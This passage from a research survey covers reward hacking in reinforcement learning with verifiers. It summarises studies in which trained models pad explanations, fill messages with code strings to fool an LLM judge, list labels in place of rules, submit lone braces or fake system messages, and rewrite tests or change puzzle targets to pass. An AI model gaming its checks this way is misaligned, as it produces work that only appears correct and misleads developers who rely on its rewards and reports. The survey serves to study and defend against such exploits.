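The researchers also tested each verifier on prepared explanations, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded. They measured its selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They call a verifier optimistic if on average it scores explanations above their exact reward, and pessimistic if it scores them below. Let u be the share of training steps in which the answers received different rewards, so that the prover could learn something. The true reward lost, compared with training on the exact reward, was roughly

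loss ≈ 1.81 × s × u for optimistic verifiers

loss ≈ 0.77 × s × u for pessimistic verifiers

For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, which gives a predicted loss of 0.207, compared with an actual loss of 0.204. But the researchers fitted both constants to the same 13 runs, so the close match is not a successful forecast. They explain the larger constant by saying that an optimistic verifier rewards a particular bad habit that the prover can learn, while a pessimistic one mainly fails to reward good answers.

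They then rewrote the training program in a different software framework and repeated the experiment with two models and several training configurations. The same four outcomes appeared, and every prover trained against the sufficiency verifier cited more features than its counterpart trained on the exact reward. The prover trained against the verifier also ended with a lower true reward in all ten comparisons, although the difference was more than two standard errors in only seven.

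The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier did average damage of 0.218 in the original runs, but only between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers changed the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but none of these accounted for the difference. The constants in the formula shrank to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error, but the estimate of how much more was very uncertain.

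Longer training on example explanations did make one prover, Phi-3.5-mini, more vulnerable. Training a weaker starting version against the sufficiency verifier did almost no measurable damage (a loss of 0.017). When the model had first trained longer on the examples, the loss was 0.087. A prover may need some competence at the task before it can exploit the verifier effectively.

The researchers also tried training on real access policies, where one or two features usually determine the decision. The task was so easy that even the run on the exact reward skipped 85 of its 150 updates, and no verifier did measurable damage. The evidence for padding therefore comes from models with about 4 billion parameters trained on one family of artificial policies.

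A low true reward doesn't prove exploitation either. In an early version of the experiment, which didn't limit the size of each update, one run on the exact reward collapsed to 0.401. That verifier had no flaw to exploit, so the training procedure itself must have been unstable. The evidence that the sufficiency runs exploited their verifier is the rise in citations.

### Code strings that overwhelmed a judge

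Froger, Andrews and colleagues also found an exploit while developing Gaia2, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone (*Gaia2*, 2026). Their verifier checks each action that changes something on the phone against a reference solution. It requires an exact match for details such as the identity of an email, and uses a language model judge to compare free text such as the body of a message.

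The researchers used an early version of this verifier as the reward for training an agent. In search tasks, such as finding the contact with whom the user has the most events, the agent's only scored action is the message that reports the answer, so the reward depended almost entirely on how the judge read that message. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated strings of code. In the published example, the judge accepted a message that begins as if to name the most frequent contact but continues with nested conditions and never names anyone.

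Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on the message's style and saw no further exploitation in their follow-up experiments. They don't report how often the exploit occurred or how long the later runs lasted. The incident shows that a prover can find this kind of flaw without anyone planting it, but it doesn't show how common such flaws are.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

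The verifier in Gaia2 relied on a language model, but a prover can also exploit a simple program that runs exactly as its designer wrote it. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. In each puzzle, the model receives descriptions of several trains, each labeled as traveling east or west, and must find a general rule that explains the difference. A correct rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car.

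The verifier applies the submitted rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on, without finding any pattern. Some answers disguised the list as a rule, for example by stating that a train goes east if it contains any of several cars identified by name.

To detect these answers, Helff and colleagues also ran each answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, while a list of names fails. They tested a range of models on 1,000 puzzles each and counted the answers that passed on the original puzzle but failed on the renamed copy.

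GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, gave such answers on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and found a real rule on only 3% of them. The larger GPT-5 gave four such answers across all 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini gave none when set to reason briefly, but gave them on 59 of the hardest 250 when set to reason at length. Listing was most common where finding a rule was hardest, which is consistent with models using it when they fail to find a rule.

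None of the eight models that the researchers classify as trained without RLVR produced any lists. This comparison suggests that RLVR was the cause, but it can't show it. The researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and nobody outside the company knows which verifiers it used. The comparison also included three OLMo models, which are open models trained with RLVR. Two of them produced no lists, and the third, a version of one of those two with longer RLVR training, produced 13.

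Helff and colleagues got stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, one with the original check as its reward and the other with the renamed check. In the first run, the training reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed puzzles leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

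The prover in the first run improved at finding rules before it began to exploit the check, and its score on renamed puzzles stopped improving but did not collapse. This result is milder than that of Huang and colleagues, who found that training eventually destroyed the prover's accuracy. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one model size, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other reasoning tasks.

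### Why static accuracy did not predict resistance

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the verifier that the prover exploited had higher precision and recall than one it didn't exploit. The prover didn't exploit the two most accurate verifiers either, so accuracy isn't a weakness in itself, but it didn't predict which verifier would be exploited.

The train puzzles show how such a measurement can miss a flaw. None of the 8,000 answers from the eight models without RLVR was a list of labels, so a developer who tested the original check on them would have found no sign of the exploit. The flaw was already in the check, but it had no effect until a prover started writing such lists.

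Even when a test collection contains an exploit, the exploit may be too rare to affect static accuracy much. Suppose a verifier accepts a lone brace 30% of the time, but only one in 10,000 wrong answers in the collection is a lone brace. The flaw adds 0.003 percentage points to the measured false positive rate. If the prover learns to submit a brace whenever it can't solve a problem, the same flaw adds almost 30 points.

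The verifier in Gaia2 had a precision of 0.99 on 450 hand-labelled attempts, but those attempts came from benchmark runs by agents that had not been trained to find the verifier's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to robustness during it. They do find that large differences in accuracy matter. In one study they cite, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a prover worse, while those with 92% or more improved it.

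Tests that include bad answers are more informative. Of the four verifiers that Huang and colleagues used in training, the fine-tuned one had the highest average attack success rate. The padded explanations in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* likewise exposed the flaw in the sufficiency verifier before any prover trained against it. But testing the verifier alone doesn't measure how easily the prover will find the flaw. Fine-tuning cut the rate at which Huang's verifier accepted random characters from 20.8% to 10.6%, but the prover still learned to send them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* therefore combines a judge's acceptance rate for each bad pattern with how often the prover writes that pattern before training.

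Training doesn't always amplify a verifier's mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained a prover against programming tests that let some wrong programs pass. They report that these false positives inflated the training reward but did not become more common over 800 steps, and that the prover's accuracy on separate problems did not suffer.

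## Which flaw does a prover find first?

A verifier can have many flaws, but training reinforces a wrong answer only if the prover writes it and the verifier accepts it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* combines these two conditions in a single quantity, exposure:

exposure = propensity × false positive rate

Propensity is how often the starting prover produces a flawed pattern, and the false positive rate here is how often the verifier accepts that pattern. Exposure is the product of the two. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the average number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

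Suppose the prover writes 256 answers per step. If it produces one pattern 2% of the time and the verifier accepts that pattern 60% of the time, the prover gets 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1, rewards per step from it. A pattern that the prover produces 1% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of the time yields about 2.3. The prover should therefore exploit the more common pattern first, even though the rarer one fools the verifier more reliably.

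### Testing the prediction

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with a language model judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 patterns, most of them from attacks that Huang and colleagues had collected. These included a lone brace, the words "Thought process:" and a bare assertion that the answer is correct.

Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns, so the researchers seeded the patterns through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with answers that fit the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these rates across three starting models so that every pattern appeared at every rate. This let them vary the model's propensity to write each pattern without changing the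 judge.

Before training, they measured each pattern's propensity on 4,000 of the prover's answers and its false positive rate on 471 problems. They then ran 36 main experiments of 300 steps each with seven judges. For each pattern, they tracked the share of test answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and passed the judge. They counted the pattern as exploited once this share had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

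The prover exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs it had neither.

Exposure also beats false positive rate and propensity at predicting whether the prover will exploit a pattern at all, but by a smaller margin. The researchers compared exploited with unexploited patterns across the 24 runs with their four main judges. The exploited pattern had the higher exposure in 97.4% of pairs, the higher false positive rate in 93.7% and the higher propensity in 84.7%.

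Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. If x is the number of rewards per step at the start, exploitation began at around step

t = 281 / x^1.03

For the two patterns in the example, this gives about steps 89 and 119. No pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step took hold in the main runs.

The researchers fitted this formula to the main runs and then recorded predictions for ten more runs. In six of the ten, they seeded only two patterns, choosing pairs for which exposure predicted one pattern and either propensity or the false positive rate predicted the other. The table shows one run for each pair.

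| Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Rewards per step | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1: claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| Pair 1: unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| Pair 2: lone brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Step 40 |
| Pair 2: "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | Step 50 |
| Pair 3: unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
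| Pair 3: fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

In all six runs, the prover first found the pattern with the higher exposure. Exploitation always began within the predicted range but earlier than the formula's central estimate.

In the other four runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a flaw. The prediction was right in three of them. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it already accepted 26% of the prover's answers overall, so the pattern did little better than an average answer and never spread.

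Exposure may also explain why Huang and colleagues saw a prover exploit their fine-tuned verifier but not the general-purpose model they made it from. The fine-tuned verifier accepts a lone brace on 63% of problems, while the general-purpose model accepts one on only 13%.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The researchers divided the training problems by how often the original model solved them in eight attempts. Hard problems were those it solved once or twice, and easy problems were those it solved five to seven times. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, even though some patterns in those runs started with as many as 9.4 rewards per step.

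If a judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

A = √(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The 7 appears because the researchers divide by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, which makes the values slightly lower than in the earlier GRPO example. If an exploit is the only accepted answer, q is 1/8 and its advantage is 2.47. If five honest answers also pass, q is 6/8 and its advantage is 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and almost two thirds of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

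The judge also rejects some exploits, so, as in Li and colleagues' derivation, a pattern gains only if its false positive rate f exceeds q. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the pattern's average advantage is roughly proportional to

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

A pattern with a false positive rate of 60% scores +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but −0.08 when it accepts 64%. So on easy problems, training can make a pattern rarer even though the judge accepts it more than half the time. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference between the runs.

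### How a second flaw can displace the first

In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In one of these, the run with the lone brace, the judge accepted about a fifth of all answers at the start, so both patterns did much better than average. The brace spread first because the prover wrote it almost four times as often as the other pattern.

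As braces filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards 69%, the rate at which the judge wrongly accepted a brace. A brace then had almost no advantage over the rest of its group. "Thought process:" still had an advantage because the judge accepted it 86% of the time, so training began to favor it.

Another pattern can replace the first exploit only if the prover still writes it. In the first run in the table, the unsupported explanation had the higher false positive rate, but the prover stopped writing it before it could replace the first exploit. Exposure measured before training therefore predicts the first exploit, but not necessarily the last one.

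### Where the first flawed answers come from

All of these exploits depended on seeding. In three control runs, the researchers trained an unseeded prover on hard problems against the most vulnerable judge, and the prover exploited no flaws in 300 steps. The experiments therefore show which available flaw a prover exploits first, but not how often an ordinary prover would find one.

Some provers find flaws without seeding. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training against a judge that answered only yes or no collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the prover learned to submit empty answers.

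Fine-tuning data can also introduce a flaw by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two files. One file contained the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other the test. The models could edit both files, so they could pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the test. The oracle was a separate check against the original puzzle.

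When the researchers trained eight models on this task with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, in which o4-mini had tampered with the test when it couldn't solve the puzzle. When the six fine-tuned models were trained with reinforcement learning again, two cheated in 80 to 90% of their answers at the peak. Two others cheated less than 20% of the time, and one, Llama3.1-8B, almost never did.

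The researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the whole procedure with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models that had cheated most. The model then almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Since the reinforcement learning was identical, this is good evidence that the contaminated examples caused the cheating in that model.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheats from 5% to 20% while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. For Llama-3.2-3B, a higher share made cheating start sooner, but the cheating rate reached about 80% at every share. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share also affected the final rate, which was about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats and around half at higher shares.

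The fine-tuning data may also determine the kind of exploit. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, always changed the target instead. In one puzzle it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, but it could only reach 175, so it replaced the target with 175. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

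### Flaws that accompany right or wrong answers

In the experiments with judges, the exploit made up the entire answer, so a prover that used it did not attempt the problem. Other exploits can appear in correct answers as well as wrong ones, which affects whether the prover learns them and how much harm they do.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker accepted correct answers and any answer containing a chosen word. Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 85.6% of test problems after training with a checker that accepted only correct answers, 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

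The model learned a different habit in each case. In one, it began answers with "Certainly" and usually went on to do the sum correctly. In the other, it used the word "python" by writing a program it could not run and then inventing the output. A different model never wrote "python" before or during training, so the flaw had zero exposure. That model learned as well as it would have with an exact checker, even though the flaw was still there.

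To measure what a phrase brings with it, the researchers calculated its conditional advantage. This is the average GRPO advantage that answers containing the phrase would have if an exact checker scored them. A positive value means that answers with the phrase tend to be better than average. They tested about 60 three-word phrases, training a separate prover for each. Four of the results were:

| Phrase the checker accepts | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | Correct answers at the end |
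|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Both common phrases spread. "To the result" appears naturally in correct working, so the prover kept solving many of the sums. With "reason step by", it learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. Of the two rarer phrases, "add the first" spread along with correct working. With the other, "let me verify", the prover stopped writing the phrase and did about as well as with an exact checker.

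The last result doesn't fit the exposure account well. The checker accepted every answer containing "let me verify", and at 256 answers per step, answers with that phrase would have received about 15 rewards per step at the start, far more than the 1.92 at which patterns took hold in the other study. One possible reason is that these phrases are a small part of a long answer, so most of each reward reinforces other words. The threshold of 1.92 may therefore apply only to short exploits that replace the whole answer.

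How reliably a flaw works also matters. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the prover didn't exploit the word, and training was only slightly slower than with an exact checker. This also fits Li and colleagues' threshold, because a word that works half the time is a disadvantage once the prover solves more than half the problems.

A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers does not always train a better prover. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, and the prover stopped improving at a mediocre level. The researchers then made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of accepted errors, but the prover did worse, possibly because the rewards now pushed all its errors in one direction.

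### How often a trusted checker must step in

Egashira and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, replacing the flawed checker with an exact one at regular intervals. For flaws that had only stopped the prover from improving, using the exact checker every ten steps was mostly enough to restore learning. For the "python" flaw, which had destroyed the prover's accuracy, training still collapsed at that rate, and an exact check every second step was needed to prevent it.

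The prover usually kept the exploit even when the remedy worked. It learned to combine the word that the flawed checker accepted with correct reasoning. That checker then gave every answer the same reward and no longer affected training, so all the useful feedback came from the exact checker. The remedy therefore requires a checker that developers can trust on every problem where they use it. Such a checker may be expensive or impossible to build outside tasks like arithmetic.

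### Biases in judges of open-ended answers

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar effect in tasks where a judge scores written answers against a list of criteria. In its testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores the quality of an answer and another adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The prover trains on the total, and the researchers track the quality score separately.

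Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and health questions, with four kinds of bonus, which rewarded specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The prover exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478.

To explain the timing, the researchers compared how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. The odds of a feature are the share of answers that have it divided by the share that don't. The odds ratio is the odds among good answers divided by the odds among bad ones, so a value below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers.

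| Task | Bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, the prover reinforces it while learning the task. The pattern resembles the conditional advantage result, but it is based on only three runs per task.

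The prover never exploited the bonus for blessings in instruction following or the bonus for format in health questions. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the prover to find them in the time available. That would fit the exposure account, but they did not test it by making the features more common.

Finding a bias and using it consistently can also take different amounts of time. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded at least 95% of the time for three of them but only 66% for the format. In instruction following, the format exploit spread unusually slowly. Changing the size of the bonus barely affected how fast it spread, which suggests that the prover's difficulty in producing the format slowed it.

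### Why starting frequency is not enough

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) analyzed 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the prover's answers were hacks. Some provers that hacked more often before training reached onset later than others that had hacked less. Even runs with the same starting prover and settings could reach it at different steps.

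The training procedure explained part of the variation. Hacking could start earlier when the prover wrote more answers to each problem, probably because it was more likely to discover a rare hack. It also started earlier when training moved from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. One possible reason is that correct answers become rare once the hard problems arrive, so hacks compete with fewer of them, as in the experiments with hard and easy problems.

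Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how rewards on one problem change the prover's behavior on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a small model, they predicted the median onset for a larger model under eight new training procedures with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each procedure. The simulator needs reference runs on the same set of problems, so it can't replace an audit when a developer has no such runs.

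In one group of runs, the prover could see a few example tests. At first, most of the wrong programs that passed them were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated, possibly because listing outputs is a single strategy that works on many problems.

Li and colleagues measured how much such a difference can matter when a developer repairs a verifier. The verifier for their small multiplication network accepted one particular wrong answer on every problem, and other wrong answers on only one problem each. They compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors, so counting the remaining errors would not have distinguished them. After training, the network was 98.7% accurate with the shared answer removed and 90.9% accurate with the scattered ones removed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38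 percentage points.

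## When does a fixed verifier produce real skill?

For some tasks, a prover can attach a certificate to its answer. A certificate is short evidence that a simple program can check and that no wrong answer can have. A verifier that requires a valid certificate is sound, so the prover has nothing to exploit.

### Certificates that only correct answers can have

The greatest common divisor of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both. Suppose a prover answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As its certificate, it sends two whole numbers, 1 and −1, that combine the inputs into the answer:

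1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

The verifier checks this sum and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. The divisions show that 53 is a common divisor. The sum shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, 53. If the prover answers 51, the divisions fail. If it answers 1, the divisions succeed, but no multiples of 212 and 159 add up to 1, since both numbers are multiples of 53.

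In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained provers against this verifier. They define a prover's verifiability as the share of problems on which the verifier accepts its answer. If a verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s, a prover with verifiability β is correct on at least β − s of the problems. For this verifier s is 0, so any rise in verifiability is a rise in correct answers.

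The researchers trained the prover, a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from the verifier | 98.9% | 78.3% |
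| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Reinforcement learning worked but was slow, taking four million iterations and more than a month on one graphics processor. It started from a model that could prove fewer than half of its answers. The researchers began with imitation because reinforcement learning updates the prover only when the verifier accepts, so the starting model must already succeed some of the time.

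The intermediate steps in the last row come from the Euclidean algorithm, the standard way to calculate the two numbers in the certificate. Every prover did better than it could have by only copying out those steps, since a prover that did so would have failed on pairs that need more steps than its training examples showed.

The table also shows a drawback of soundness, which is that the verifier rejects correct answers the prover cannot prove. After imitation alone, the prover got almost every answer right but could prove only three in five.

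Amit and colleagues describe RLVR as an implementation of their reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty added, but most RLVR verifiers have no proof of soundness. Even for the discriminative verifier that Huang and colleagues' prover failed to exploit, the only evidence of soundness is its test results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes another difference, which is that Amit's verifier also checks each answer when someone uses the trained model, so the user can discard any answer without a valid proof.

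The approach needs a person to design a proof system for each task. Hammond and Adam-Day contrast these hand-crafted verifiers with learned ones. Amit and colleagues list as a limitation the need to train a separate model for each ability.

### Provers trained against Lean

Formal proof checkers save some of that work because one checker can be used for a very wide range of mathematics. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes its statement.

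*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned to find Lean proofs. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a prover can't earn its reward with a persuasive but broken argument. AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that it had automatically translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia (2025). Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal standard.

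*GAR* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps Lean as the verifier but changes the problems during training. In each round, one model turns existing statements into new problems, and another program translates them into Lean. The prover attempts each problem several times, and Lean checks the attempts. GRPO then updates both the prover and the model that writes the problems, which keeps the difficulty in line with what the prover can do.

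This was applied to two models already specialized in Lean proofs. On the MiniF2F benchmark, pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose by an average of 4.20% in relative terms. On the harder ProofNet benchmark, one model improved from 22.58% to 25.81%. The gains are modest, but Lean accepted a proof for each additional problem counted as solved.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses the problem its author intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used Lean benchmarks and their variants. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 were mechanically confirmed, for example by a counterexample to a supposed theorem. The audit also found missing assumptions, simplified problems and wrong translations.

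Some of these defects make a benchmark problem too easy. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a prover can "solve" the problem by deriving the contradiction. Other defects make a problem impossible, as when a translator leaves out a necessary assumption. Lean's conventions can also give a formula that looks right an unexpected meaning. Subtracting 5 from 3, for example, gives 0 if both are natural numbers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed, on corrected parts of the benchmarks, that defects had raised some reported scores and lowered others.

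Translation errors can also affect training. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct, even though Lean has checked the proofs. Yet models trained with this check scored about as well as models trained with the true answers, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison. A mistranslated statement may still be a real theorem, and proving it may still be useful practice. A translation error that recurs across many problems is more dangerous, because a prover could learn to look for it.

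### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Most verifiers make errors, but a prover can't exploit errors that occur at random. If a verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, a wrong answer that passed once is no more likely to pass next time than any other wrong answer.

Under this assumption, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference between them is

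J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

An exact verifier has a J of 1, and a verifier that ignores correctness has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

If a verifier has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J, the difference, is 0.7. When half of the prover's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.55, with correct answers 0.35 above it and wrong ones 0.35 below. With an exact verifier, they would be 0.5 above and 0.5 below. The push towards correct answers is therefore 70% as strong, and the prover needs about 1.4 times as many steps to make the same progress.

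Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive what this means for GRPO. Let b be the share of the prover's answers to a problem that are wrong, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong way to answer,

rate of change of b = −η × (J / σ) × b² × (1 − b)²

While the prover gives both right and wrong answers, all the other factors are positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of change. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If J is negative, they take over, and if J is zero, the prover drifts. When b is exactly 1, nothing changes, because training has no correct answers to reinforce.

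To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the test verdicts. The table shows the model's accuracy on separate problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Its accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
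| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the prediction in every row. The model still learned something from a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs, but it lost its ability when trained against one with a slightly negative J. The theory also predicts that every prover trained with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, but the experiment can't confirm this because all the runs stopped at the same step.

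False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, and the formula may explain why. When most answers are wrong, a verifier that makes only false negatives rarely accepts anything, so σ is small and each acceptance has more influence. At the model's starting accuracy, J / σ is about 1.6 for this verifier and 0.7 for one that makes only false positives. Late in training, when most answers are correct, the verifier with only false positives has the higher ratio. These figures assume large groups and equally difficult problems, so they are only a rough guide to the experiment.

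A high J does not protect against exploits. Like static accuracy, J measures the verifier's errors on one set of answers, and training changes the answers the prover gives.

### Where noise lowered final accuracy

Other noise experiments, which Gupta and Joshi survey, found that some provers tolerate a lot of noise. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for every answer to 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. Without noise, it reached 75.9%. Training favored wrong answers on the flipped questions, but the correct rewards on the other 60% outweighed this effect. With rewards flipped on 50% of the questions, the prover failed to learn, as the theory predicts.

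Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust. It collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that a real model will improve.

The distribution of errors within a group of answers to the same problem also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained models on programming problems and found that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because GRPO compares answers within each group. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal and produces no update, but flipping one gives that wrong answer an advantage of +2.65. At a 10% flip rate, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least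 one flipped reward.

With a KL penalty, verifier noise can permanently lower accuracy instead of only delaying learning. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the reference model. Noise weakens the push, so training settles closer to the starting accuracy, and longer training doesn't remove the difference. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, and found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the noise. They had also switched off clipping, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points, so their setup may account for part of the loss.

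Noise can also affect abilities outside the training task. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with noisy rewards.

Wrong answer keys hinder learning more than random flips do, because the same error recurs whenever the problem does. Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers in the key with wrong answers that the prover had produced. Replacing 10% of the correct answers lowered the average score across five math benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. The prover couldn't use one trick across problems, but the verifier still rewarded its existing mistakes.

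### Leaky tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang measured the effect of naturally occurring errors in a verifier. MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the additional ones. Zhang did five training runs with each set of tests.

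The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward than the stronger ones. Zhang scored both versions with extended tests on 292 separate problems, and the models trained on the stronger tests were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. The gap also stayed within the margin for two other small models.

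Some of the extra reward was justified. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the additional tests and confirmed that 1,342 (48%) were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

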